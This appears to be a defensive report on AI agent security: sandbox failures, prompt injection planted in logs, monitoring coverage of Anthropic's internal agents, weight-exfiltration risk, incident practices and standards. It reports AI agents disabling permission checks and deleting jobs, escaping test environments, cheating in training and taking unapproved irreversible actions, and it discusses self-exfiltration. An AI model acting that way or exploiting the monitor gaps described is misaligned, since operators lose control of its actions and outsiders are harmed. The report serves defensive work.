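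The first product helped programmers fix bugs. When a programmer tagged a bug report, agents read it, located the faulty code and drafted a repair for the programmer to approve. The testers played an outsider who could file reports but not change any code. They influenced the repairs and ran their own code on the servers that hosted the product. The container was poorly isolated, and they could reach stored copies of other projects' code from it.

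The second product let customers build chatbots with their own tools, including tools that ran code. The testers checked whether the container confined that code. The container placed no limits on outgoing connections, held certificates and details of internal services, and kept data from earlier sessions, so one customer might have seen another's files. The model identified one piece of code the testers asked for as potentially unsafe, but still wrote and ran it.

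The developers had relied on three defences, and none of them held:

- **Human approval:** the first team treated the programmer's tag as consent to anything the agent then did. But the programmer and the agent did not necessarily see the same text.
- **A list of permitted commands:** the filter compared the wording of commands with a list, and some permitted commands could do more than the developers had realised.
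- **Existing monitoring:** the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service, so the monitoring system did not flag them.

Two products are too few to show how common these faults are, and inside access to the first product's code sped up the testers' work. The results are still useful because most of the faults were old ones. A network allowlist and a clean, single-use container would have limited the damage in both cases, even with the model fully under the testers' control.

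Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. It had many more defences, but its main session still ran outside a sandbox by default. Its permission rules applied at so many levels that users could easily weaken them by accident.

### A reference architecture for Kubernetes

Kubernetes is software that runs containers across many machines, and companies increasingly use agents to help operate it. These agents can restart or delete systems that a business depends on. Podala Narasimha's October 2026 design combines the measures above so that several must fail before an agent can do serious harm.

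Apart from the connection to its model, the agent has no direct route to the internet or to the Kubernetes controls. All its actions go through a gateway, which checks the tool and the details of the request. For example, the gateway may let the agent change the number of running copies but not set it to zero. Kubernetes then checks the request again under separate rules, in case the gateway is faulty or someone bypasses it with a stolen token.

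He illustrates this with an attacker who plants an instruction in a log for agents to free up capacity by shutting down the checkout. The agent that reads the logs can't change anything. It passes a summary, marked as data, to a second agent that plans the work. If the second agent still requests the shutdown, the gateway blocks it, or Kubernetes does if the gateway is badly configured. A blocked request also triggers an alert.

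How much the agent may do alone depends on the action and on where it happens:

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observe (read data) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (draft a change or do a trial run) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the change before it takes effect |
| Act (change something) | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | A person approves |
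| Destroy (delete something) | A person approves | A person approves | Blocked |

An approval covers one exact request and expires, so the agent can't reuse it for something else. For the refund agent, looking up an order counts as observing, preparing a refund as proposing, paying it as acting, and deleting an order record as destroying.

The scheme works only if the software independently determines which environment a request affects. PocketOS's agent was working in staging when it deleted a production volume, so a rule based on the agent's working environment would have treated the deletion as a staging request.

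Podala Narasimha, an independent researcher, proposed the design but reports no measurements of how well it stops attacks or how much it slows work. If the same team writes the rules for all the checks, it may make the same mistake in each, so the checks are less independent than they look. Narasimha acknowledges that so many policies can become inconsistent, and that none of them can detect when a permitted action is unwise. In late 2026, Google's and Microsoft's managed Kubernetes services offered strongly isolated sandboxes, while Amazon's customers had to install and maintain their own.

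### What the restrictions cost

Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, measured how much protection comes from restricting an agent's tools and how much usefulness is lost. Their system, AgentWarden, works with OpenClaw, which by default offers at least 15 tools in every session, even though a task such as summarising a document needs only one. AgentWarden gives each session a short list of tools for its type of task. A checkpoint then examines every tool call, first with fixed rules and then with a small language model. A third component learns from past sessions which tools each type of task needs.

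The evaluation used 500 tasks, 400 ordinary and 100 malicious. AgentWarden blocked 38 of the malicious tasks, the model itself refused 54, and the other eight went through without producing a dangerous tool call. Because the model refused more than half of the malicious tasks, an organization using a more compliant model would depend more on AgentWarden.

Across all 500 tasks, the checkpoint blocked about 117 of 447 tool calls. Around 22 of those, nearly one in five, were harmless attempts to write files. Sidik and Rokach blame these errors on their training data, in which 95% of the examples were calls to block. The checkpoint also stopped all 70 attempts to run system commands. Its rules always forbid that tool, so this result shows that the rule works but doesn't show that the system can distinguish an attack from legitimate work.

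A second experiment tested AgentWarden against planted text in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. Over 949 attacks, AgentWarden reduced the success rate only from 90.3% to 88.9%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 87 of its 97 tasks, compared with 88 without AgentWarden. The restrictions stopped few attacks because the planted text misused tools that the agent needed for its job. For example, a fraudster who tricks the refund agent into paying him uses the refund tool, which would be on any sensible list of permitted tools. CaMeL addresses that problem directly, but it reduces the number of completed tasks by more.

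The learning component failed in later testing, where it offered the same single tool for every type of task, and the system fell back on handwritten lists. Those lists provide most of the reduction in unnecessary tools, so a small organization could get much of the benefit by writing its own list.

Isolation can also make an agent more useful if it reduces how often the agent has to ask for permission. Lebanon24 reports that in research by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands over four weeks in response to roughly 132,000 user requests, or nearly ten commands per request. At that rate, a programmer who made 30 requests a day and approved every command would click "allow" about 290 times a day. A sandbox could let harmless commands run without asking, but the data doesn't show how many of those clicks it would save.

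### The NCSC's interim guidance

The NCSC aimed its August 2026 advice mainly at organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents. It advises them to write down, before deployment, what the agent's task does and does not cover, with "red lines" the agent must not cross. It then advises them to work out what could go wrong and add controls where the possible damage exceeds what they will accept. Mascellino reports that the NCSC also recommends separating the agent, its supporting systems and the model where possible.

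According to the guidance, agents should always run in a sandbox, and organisations can judge how strict theirs is on two scales. The four-level network scale runs from unrestricted access to no external access, with the model hosted locally. The computing scale runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work, without isolation, to one on dedicated hardware. Few companies could do ordinary business at the strictest network level. The refund agent has to reach a payment service, and hosting a model locally would make the shop responsible for securing it. The scales are more useful for checking whether a risky agent is at the least strict end than for setting a target for every agent.

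Some of the advice takes little effort to follow. An organisation can run early experiments during office hours, when people are available to intervene, and allow overnight work once the controls have proved effective. It can also make its agents easy for outsiders to identify, for example by using internet addresses that can be traced to it. If the refund agent sent the courier hundreds of false claims, the courier would know which organisation to contact.

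The NCSC wants human oversight and technical controls together for higher-risk uses. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, the UK AI Security Institute credited human review and good security practice with limiting the damage from an incident in its own testing, and rated human vigilance above technical barriers for more capable agents. This evidence comes from one incident, and consent fatigue limits how far a company can rely on vigilance. Greenberg reports that earlier, firmer NCSC guidance said organisations should not deploy an agent whose actions they can't understand, monitor or contain.

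### The ten incident practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that cover what to do before, during and after a control incident. The practices build on NIST's incident-response guide. The news site CyberScoop, quoted in The Vanguard USA, called them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests. The National Law Review sets them out in five phases.

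**Prepare (practices 1 and 2).** Developers should give agents minimal access, use infrastructure once then discard it, and route permitted network traffic through a monitored gateway. They should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often, and restrict any means by which an agent could leave code behind to run later. They should pay particular attention to channels for copying model weights or running a model without monitoring. The agencies also call for drills, outside auditors, a way for outsiders to report problems, and a risk assessment that senior leaders accept before a run begins. Checking whether the test machines were offline would have exposed the misunderstanding behind Anthropic's incidents.

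**Detect (3 and 4).** Developers should define each agent's boundaries and monitor the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. They should place canaries outside those boundaries, keep agents away from the logs, and test their monitors by attacking them. A monitor may itself be a language model, so the agencies advise treating whatever an agent writes as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it.

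**Respond (5 and 6).** Investigators need the model weights, the environment and time-stamped logs, including rejected requests. People should verify the key facts, and any AI used for cross-checking should come from a different model family. Affected runs should stop automatically, and similar agents should pause. Developers also need a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after the June alert, a decision that an automatic rule would not have left to them.

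**Recover (7).** Developers should rebuild from verified copies and confirm that every containment layer works before restarting anything. They should also replay the incident to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it. A replay might have revealed the gap that let OpenAI's agents back onto the internet a day after its tests resumed in July. After an incident in training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.

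**Report (8 to 10).** Developers should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. They should share timelines and transcripts with those organisations' responders and meet any legal duty to report. The agencies also ask them to tell NIST and NSA voluntarily about incidents and near-misses and, where appropriate, to inform the public as soon as feasible.

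The practices closely fit the summer's failures, but they came out afterward, so the fit is weak evidence that they would prevent the next failure. They also assume resources that most companies lack. The shop can't preserve the weights of a rented model, but it can follow most of the advice on access, logs, shutdown and restarting.

### Who the practices leave out

The Mitiga executive who wrote in TechRadar objects that the document is for laboratories, while the organisations harmed in 2026 were outsiders. None of the victims he lists was training or testing an agent at the time. The document says its practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, but that description still excludes a police department with a public tip form.

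His best example concerns credentials. Under the practices, a laboratory should revoke the credentials it controls, but if an agent has created a new login or access token inside a victim's systems, only the victim can find and cancel it. He suggests that potential victims watch for unusual behaviour in the systems that agents act on, keep audit logs for longer, and make sure that laboratories know whom to contact. He also suggests that companies buying agents write notification terms into their contracts. His firm sells related services, but most of this advice is sensible, and a shop could follow much of it at little cost.

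NIST's plans partly address the lack of guidance for victims. ExecutiveGov reports that future phases may cover training and evaluation of agentic AI, which would still leave victims out. According to MeriTalk, the broader road map that NIST published after its workshop includes an update of the main incident-response guide, as well as guidance for incidents involving autonomous agents, the systems they run on and their suppliers. Starting with laboratories also makes sense, because only they could have stopped the summer's incidents at the source. Until the wider guidance appears, victims depend on laboratories choosing to follow a voluntary practice and notify them.

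BeyondTrust's expert points out that the definition of a control incident depends on whether anyone instructed the agent, which responders usually don't know while an incident is under way. They have an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions. This is a fair criticism of using the definition in the first hour, but the shop doesn't need to know the answer before it revokes the agent's access. The manager can work out the cause in the morning if the logs include the text the agent read.

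## Protecting model weights and computing clusters

Stolen model weights are harder to contain than a stolen access key, because a company can revoke the key but can't disable a copy of the weights. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key to models including Claude Mythos Preview, though not the weights themselves, and had access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's 186-page document.

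### Why weights are worth stealing

Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, but the result is a set of files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief still needs expensive chips to run it, which may stop a small criminal gang but not a government.

Someone who steals a model's weights also gets more than the developer sells. According to rud.is, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests, and only invited organisations can use Mythos 5. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5.

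Attackers have cheaper ways to copy a model's abilities than stealing its weights. In distillation, for example, they collect thousands of a model's answers and train another model on them. Anthropic makes this harder by having a second model paraphrase some of the text that Fable 5 produces between tool calls, though it says the defence is not yet highly robust. It also expects weight theft to become more attractive as it blocks other ways of copying its models.

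A rival might want the developer's methods more than its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by the US research organisation RAND, identifies 44 ways to steal them. Methods are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some can leak in a short conversation.

Secrecy matters much less to a shop that downloads an open model, since anyone can download the same weights. The shop should still check that nobody has altered the file. If it has trained the model further on customers' tickets, it should keep its version private, because the model may reproduce the customers' details.

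### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Each security level (SL) describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop. The report identifies 38 distinct routes of attack, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, from Irregular, a testing company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

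| Level | Attacker | For example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Someone trying passwords from an old leak |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A hacker who scans hundreds of companies and picks the weakest |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A gang that bribes an engineer |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | An intelligence service with the developer on a long list of targets |
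| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | About 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion |

OpenAI and Anthropic are at level 3 or slightly below it, according to security assessments that the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) says the ratings came from two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the ratings, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic's rating is consistent with the company's August report, which says that its protections are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states able to exploit chains of previously unknown software flaws. The report adds that no leading developer can stop those attackers yet.

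Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, a level on a scale it devised itself. The name is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, which belongs to a separate scale.

Under the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models set their own security goal and name the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any others the developer expects. The chapter also treats models that copy themselves out or sabotage work as insider threats. It calls for strict access controls on weights, encryption, protection of the hardware and independent security reviews, although developers may use other measures that achieve the same aims. A developer could probably satisfy the chapter without reaching SL5, because the security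 required depends largely on which attackers it says it expects.

### Keeping the weights in

The simplest way to protect model weights is to let fewer people and programs access them. Some developers have kept weights on researchers' own laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, though the speaker expected this to become rarer. Anthropic now requires two people to approve access to weights, and staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The company says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it has also cut the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights.

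The most detailed plan for going further is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers, data centre companies and government specialists. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping weights in "weight enclaves", small groups of machines inside a network with no outside connections. Nobody could write code interactively in an enclave, so a researcher who wanted to change how a model runs would have to get the code tested and cryptographically signed first.

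**Outgoing data.** Weights are much larger than almost anything else that needs to leave an enclave, so a slow connection can make theft impractical:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ outgoing data rate

Copying one terabyte of model weights takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, but 93 days at a megabit per second. The slower connection can still carry about 125,000 characters of text a second, or around 40 pages. Making the theft take two years would require limiting the connection to about 127 kilobits per second, or five pages a second. That might be enough for a research team but not for a popular chatbot.

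Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an intruder controls the software undetected. A thief can still shorten the theft by compressing the weights, or avoid the limit by carrying out a drive. The draft therefore also requires at least two authorised people to be present in the secure area at all times.

**Encryption during use.** Companies routinely encrypt stored files and network traffic, but a chip has to decrypt weights to calculate with them. On an ordinary server, an intruder who controls the main computer may be able to read them at that point. The draft describes a way to prevent this:

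1. The AI chip uses a key built in during manufacture to prove its identity and show that it is running approved software.
2. The system holding the weights checks this proof and sends them in encrypted form.
3. The chip blocks the main computer from its memory, then decrypts the weights.
4. It encrypts its results again before the main computer can read them.

Chips on sale do not yet do all of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected part of the computer's CPU to isolate their memory, and commercial designs are not built to withstand physical attacks on the chip. An attacker might also leak the weights by combining several operations that are each authorised. New hardware features take years to develop, so a developer that wants them by 2029 has to ask chip makers now.

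**Suppliers.** Tampering before delivery can defeat every measure above, because a chip with a hidden flaw may leak the weights however carefully its owner controls access. Thiergart and colleagues recommend physically inspecting critical parts, including by X-ray. They also require encrypted connections between sites to pass through two encryption devices in series, each from a different maker, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Anthropic's machines run only programs on an approved list.

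Training data comes from outside too, and attackers can poison it. Under the draft, all external data would stay in a separate area until automated screening clears it, and people would review anything the screening flags. But the draft acknowledges that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

### Agents inside the laboratory

These protections were designed mainly to stop human thieves. AI developers now also use agents to write code and run experiments on the clusters that hold the weights. An agent with that access is an insider, and the developer cannot interview it or check its background. But the developer can record everything the agent does, which would be impractical and unacceptable with an employee.

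Anthropic does not yet log all of its internal AI use. rud.is describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The employee's use of AI was neither logged nor covered by automated monitoring. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

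The same report gives unusually exact figures for how much internal traffic Anthropic's monitors, which are themselves Claude models, examined in the period to mid-July:

| Internal traffic | Share examined |
| --- | --- |
| Model output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | 25% |
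| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

If the monitors pick actions at random, they have a 94% chance of examining at least one of ten harmful actions in the category where they check 25% of actions. In the 0.2% category, they would have only an 18% chance of examining at least one of 100 harmful actions, and would still have to recognise the problem. Researchers review about 50 cases a week by hand. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. Anthropic said on 31 August that monitoring now covered most other internal use of agents based on its leading models.

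The most serious thing an agent could do is self-exfiltrate, meaning copy its own weights to a computer outside the developer's control. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed a full escape of this kind as hypothetical in October. Agents have come closer to the steps that would precede one. During the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's models also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*.

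Anthropic argues that it would catch and limit an attempt at self-exfiltration. The blogger thezvi doubts this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, partly because the company was slow to notice its models' break-ins during testing. Those tests ran on a partner's machines, where no weights were stored, but the delay weakens any argument that depends on Anthropic noticing in time. A hardware limit on outgoing data is stronger protection because it does not depend on detection and works the same way against people and models.

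The SL5 draft applies this idea to automated research. A model that designs an experiment would run inside the enclave with its weights, while the experiment's code would run on confined machines outside it. If that code misbehaved, it could spoil the research but should not be able to reach the weights. Thiergart and colleagues recognise misaligned models as a distinct kind of insider, but they leave specific defences against them to later versions of the draft.

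Human insiders are still a risk. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, he had also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If the allegation is true, the tool gave a suspected spy a quick way to search the company's documents. An internal assistant should therefore have no more access than the employee using it, and perhaps less.

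### What the laboratories changed in 2026

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April, before the summer's incidents, because it judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new product features. Teams had to meet criteria before they returned to their old jobs, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic also cut permanent access to weights, set its clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity.

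That work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies. After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside tests resumed once partners agreed to check before each evaluation that the test environment was sealed.

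The company also paused riskier parts of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for manual review. Faulty tasks are a security problem because a model that learns to get round obstacles in training is a greater insider threat. When Anthropic froze changes to its tasks for about a month in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of them for faults, such as rewarding a model for cheating.

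OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August, one person familiar with the matter told NDTV. Five people said staff had already been warning managers for years, in some cases before ChatGPT launched in 2022, that outsiders could obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily. For example, anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show that its security programme is working.

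The number of engineers reassigned measures effort, and both companies chose which changes to publicise. The December assessments are the only outside check on the results so far, and they rated both companies about two levels below the top.

### Whether the highest level is attainable

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach security level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to have the protections running within six months of deciding to use them. Its draft describes the kind of buildings in which governments already protect secrets, and much of it adapts US rules for classified facilities and networks. The security chiefs of OpenAI and other technology companies contributed, though according to the draft this does not mean they endorse it.

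Thiergart and colleagues' own list of open questions is the best evidence that the goal is uncertain. They do not know whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data, or whether long-distance connections can withstand a determined state. The third question became harder to answer in December, when the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened some existing encryption, though officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. Spies can store encrypted data now and wait until they can read it, but this is less worrying for weights than for diplomatic messages because a model may be obsolete by then.

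Level 5 would also slow research. Developers increasingly train models across several sites, which exchange huge amounts of data. Under the draft, enclaves at different sites could not connect directly, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. According to the draft, this might make such training infeasible. Researchers would also work in shielded rooms without wireless devices and wait for approval before their code could access the weights.

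Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, argues that competition is now so intense that company leaders will not give up speed for security, even against hostile states. Anthropic's decision to stop most product work for security is some evidence against this. But that pause lasted months, while level 5 would slow every experiment for as long as the rules applied. A developer that accepted the delay alone could fall behind its rivals.

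An isolated network also cannot serve the public. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet has to keep a copy of the weights on machines that customers can reach, and a spy can try to steal that copy. The draft is designed mainly for models that a company keeps for its own research, on the expectation that these will become the most valuable. Level 5 may be achievable for them by the end of the decade if governments help with vetting and chip makers start soon. It looks unachievable for a model with millions of users, so a developer that fears theft by a state would have to delay the release or keep the model in-house.

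## Standards and guidance: who has published what

A laboratory that wants to protect its model weights can start from one detailed draft, while the owner of the refund agent has about a dozen documents to choose from that governments, standards bodies and industry groups wrote for different purposes. These documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, and some of the most relevant were still unfinished in December 2026.

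### Five kinds of document

**Government guidance** is advice from government agencies. Examples include the joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners and the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It reflects what informed officials thought sensible when they published it. A company's claim to follow it doesn't establish that the company is secure, because nobody checks the claim. Much of the guidance also depends on terms like "high-risk", which readers interpret for themselves.

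**A control catalogue** is a long list of safeguards from which an organisation selects the ones it needs. The best known is NIST's SP 800-53, in which control AC-06 is least privilege. An auditor can check whether the shop has applied that control by examining the refund agent's account. A catalogue leaves many values blank. For example, another control requires a system to limit failed logins, but the organisation sets the number. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one type of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the writers of an overlay can select controls, modify them, add advice and set some of the blank values.

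**A management-system standard** is used to certify how an organisation runs a process, not whether a product is secure. The one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. The shop could in principle earn a certificate while letting its agent refund up to £10,000 without review, provided it had assessed the risk, put a manager in charge of the decision and reviewed that decision regularly. The certificate would show that somebody is responsible and keeps records, but the auditor would not have tried to hijack the agent.

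**A product baseline** sets minimum security requirements for the product itself. ETSI, a European standards body for telecoms and computing, has published one for AI models and systems. A tester could check a supplier's refund agent against it before the shop buys the agent. The shop could still make the agent insecure by giving it an administrator's key.

**A protocol specification** defines the messages that programs exchange, so that products from different makers work together. Testers can check precisely whether software follows it, but malicious software can follow it too. A specification also states what developers must, should or may do, and a product that skips the optional parts can still conform.

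OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes the closest thing to guidance, a list of threats to agents. Teams can use it to check that they have considered each threat.

### The position in December 2026

NIST has three projects that are relevant to agents. It announced the first, a programme of work, in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. It tracks the other two on its pages *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* and *Cyber SI Profile*. Those two had "AI" in their names until the executive order on "super intelligence". NIST has not changed the wording of earlier documents, so a search may turn up either name.

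| Body | Document | Date | Status | Voluntary? | What it offers on agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST | AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | Programme under way | Yes | Support for industry standards, open protocols and research |
| NIST | Control overlays for AI systems | Outline, January 2026 | No draft for agents listed | Yes | Will select controls for single agents and groups of agents |
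| NIST | Cyber AI Profile | December 2025 | Preliminary draft, comments under review | Yes | Security goals for AI systems in general |
| ASD's ACSC and five partners | Careful adoption of agentic AI services | May 2026 | Published | Yes | Low-risk tasks, narrow access, approval where errors are costly |
| IMDA | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, version 1.5 | May 2026, updated June | Published, with further revisions planned | Yes | Limits on access, named responsibilities, checks on human reviewers |
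| ISO and IEC | ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Published | Yes, with certificates available | A process for managing any kind of AI |
| ISO and IEC | ISO/IEC 27090 | Not yet published in 2025 | Draft in 2025 | Yes | Advice on security threats to AI systems in general |
| ETSI | Baseline security requirements for AI | April 2025 | Published, later as a European Standard | Yes | Minimum requirements for AI systems, including limited permissions |
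| OWASP | Top 10 for Agentic Applications | December 2025 | Published | Yes | Ten main threats to agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance | AI Controls Matrix | July 2025 | Published | Yes | Controls for AI services in the cloud |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Model Context Protocol | First released 2024 | Published, revised regularly | Yes, but needed to connect | Message formats between agents and tools |
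| Linux Foundation | Agent2Agent (A2A) | First released 2025 | Published, revised regularly | Yes, but needed to connect | Message formats between agents |

The NCSC's interim advice, the ten identity tenets and the ten incident practices are voluntary too.

### NIST's unfinished projects

NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. Its goals are to help industry write standards for agents, support open protocols, and advance research into agent security and identity. The initiative contains no requirements for companies to comply with.

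The centre that runs it began with a request for information, whose subjects included weaknesses peculiar to agents, human supervision, secure development and monitoring, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The centre also planned sessions in April at which people in finance, health care and education could explain what was holding back their sectors' use of AI.

Pillsbury writes that NIST's work is not binding, though it often influences what supervisors expect and what large customers put in their contracts. An article on the legal news site Mondaq, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, goes further and describes the initiative as the point at which agent risk becomes a matter of regulatory compliance. Pillsbury's account is more accurate, and even the Mondaq article predicts that the work will lead to voluntary guidelines.

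The control overlays should eventually be more useful to the shop, because they will pick out specific safeguards. An outline that NIST (2026) issued in January shows the planned form of each entry:

1. The control's number and name, such as AC-06, least privilege.
2. Whether NIST's standard set of controls for systems of moderate impact already includes it.
3. The stage at which it applies, such as training or deployment.
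4. Recommended values for any blanks, and advice on applying the control to AI.
5. The known attacks on AI that it helps to counter.

NIST assumes that an organisation using the overlays already has a security programme and has put in place the whole moderate-impact set, which contains hundreds of controls. A bank may well have done this, but a small online shop almost certainly hasn't, so the overlay would build on controls the shop doesn't have. NIST asked reviewers whether the assumption was right.

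The timetable has also slipped. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved this to the third quarter, which ended in June. As of 2 December, the only newer item on the project's page was a notice of the name change. The first overlay covers predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants. Agents come last, after generative AI and controls for developers. NIST intends, if it has the resources, to finish every volume in 2027, which now looks ambitious.

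NIST based its Cyber AI Profile on its Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of results that a security programme should achieve, such as access permissions that follow least privilege. The profile, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies the framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The refund agent falls in the first area, since Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the draft gives AI in customer service as an example.

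A profile helps a security team decide what to work on first, but not how to do it. The shop would learn that it should limit the agent's access, but not which token to issue. NIST held three online working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026 and was still reviewing comments in mid-November. According to the abstract of NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), NIST will use those comments to prepare an initial public draft, so the final version probably won't be published soon.

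### The Five Eyes guidance

The six agencies' guidance of 1 May 2026 is final and deals only with AI agents. It was the first joint guidance on agents from the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of five countries, after general guides to AI security in 2023 and 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026).

The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

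- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs. In their example, a purchasing agent can reach payments, email and contracts, and an attacker who compromises one minor tool gains all of that access.
- **Design and configuration:** the organisation sets the agent up badly, for instance by checking its permissions only at start-up.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a way that nobody intended. An agent that must keep a server running might turn off security updates, because updates need a restart.
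- **Structural:** a fault spreads through connected agents and tools. Agents might pass an unclear task back and forth until they exhaust the system, or one might treat another's invented answer as a fact.
- **Accountability:** nobody can establish which component caused an action, or why.

The categories overlap. For example, the agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and has permission to write almost anywhere on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. The agencies class this as a behaviour risk, but it fits at least as well under privilege. The difference matters to the shop because it can correct a permission in an afternoon, but may never be able to correct a model's judgement.

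Within months, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a real case in a notice of 11 August. An agent had removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its own user had asked. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it.

Crowell & Moring groups the agencies' recommended practices by stage. Designers should restrict access and keep a register of authorised agents, and the organisation should regularly compare that register with the agents it finds running. Developers should test agents in simulations and attack them deliberately. Companies should introduce agents gradually and monitor them, with human review wherever an error would have serious consequences.

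The agencies also suggest considering whether the job needs an agent. Simplifying or dropping a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it. If half the shop's tickets come from customers who can't find the courier's tracking page, a clearer link would prevent those tickets and need no access to the payment system.

The guidance recommends that organisations manage AI security within their existing security programme, because an agent is still software that runs on computers and networks. An appendix lists the security measures to have in place before introducing agents. Like NIST's overlays, the guidance therefore works best for organisations that already do security well.

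### Singapore's framework

Singapore announced its framework for agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, calls it the first in the world to give businesses a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA has since revised it using comments from more than 60 companies. Version 1.5 includes case studies from firms such as the bank OCBC, Tencent and Google, so it reflects practice more than most of these documents do. However, the companies chose what to report, and few would volunteer a failure.

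IMDA's advice covers four areas: limits on risk before deployment, human accountability, technical controls, and responsible use by the people who work with the agent. IMDA also distinguishes an agent's privilege, which it calls "action-space", from its autonomy.

The framework describes four levels of human involvement:

1. The agent proposes every action, and a person approves each one.
2. The agent and a person work together, with approval at significant steps such as any payment.
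3. The agent works alone except at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above "a predefined amount".
4. The agent works without approval, and a person may audit its actions afterwards.

The shop that asks a clerk to approve only large refunds is at the third level.

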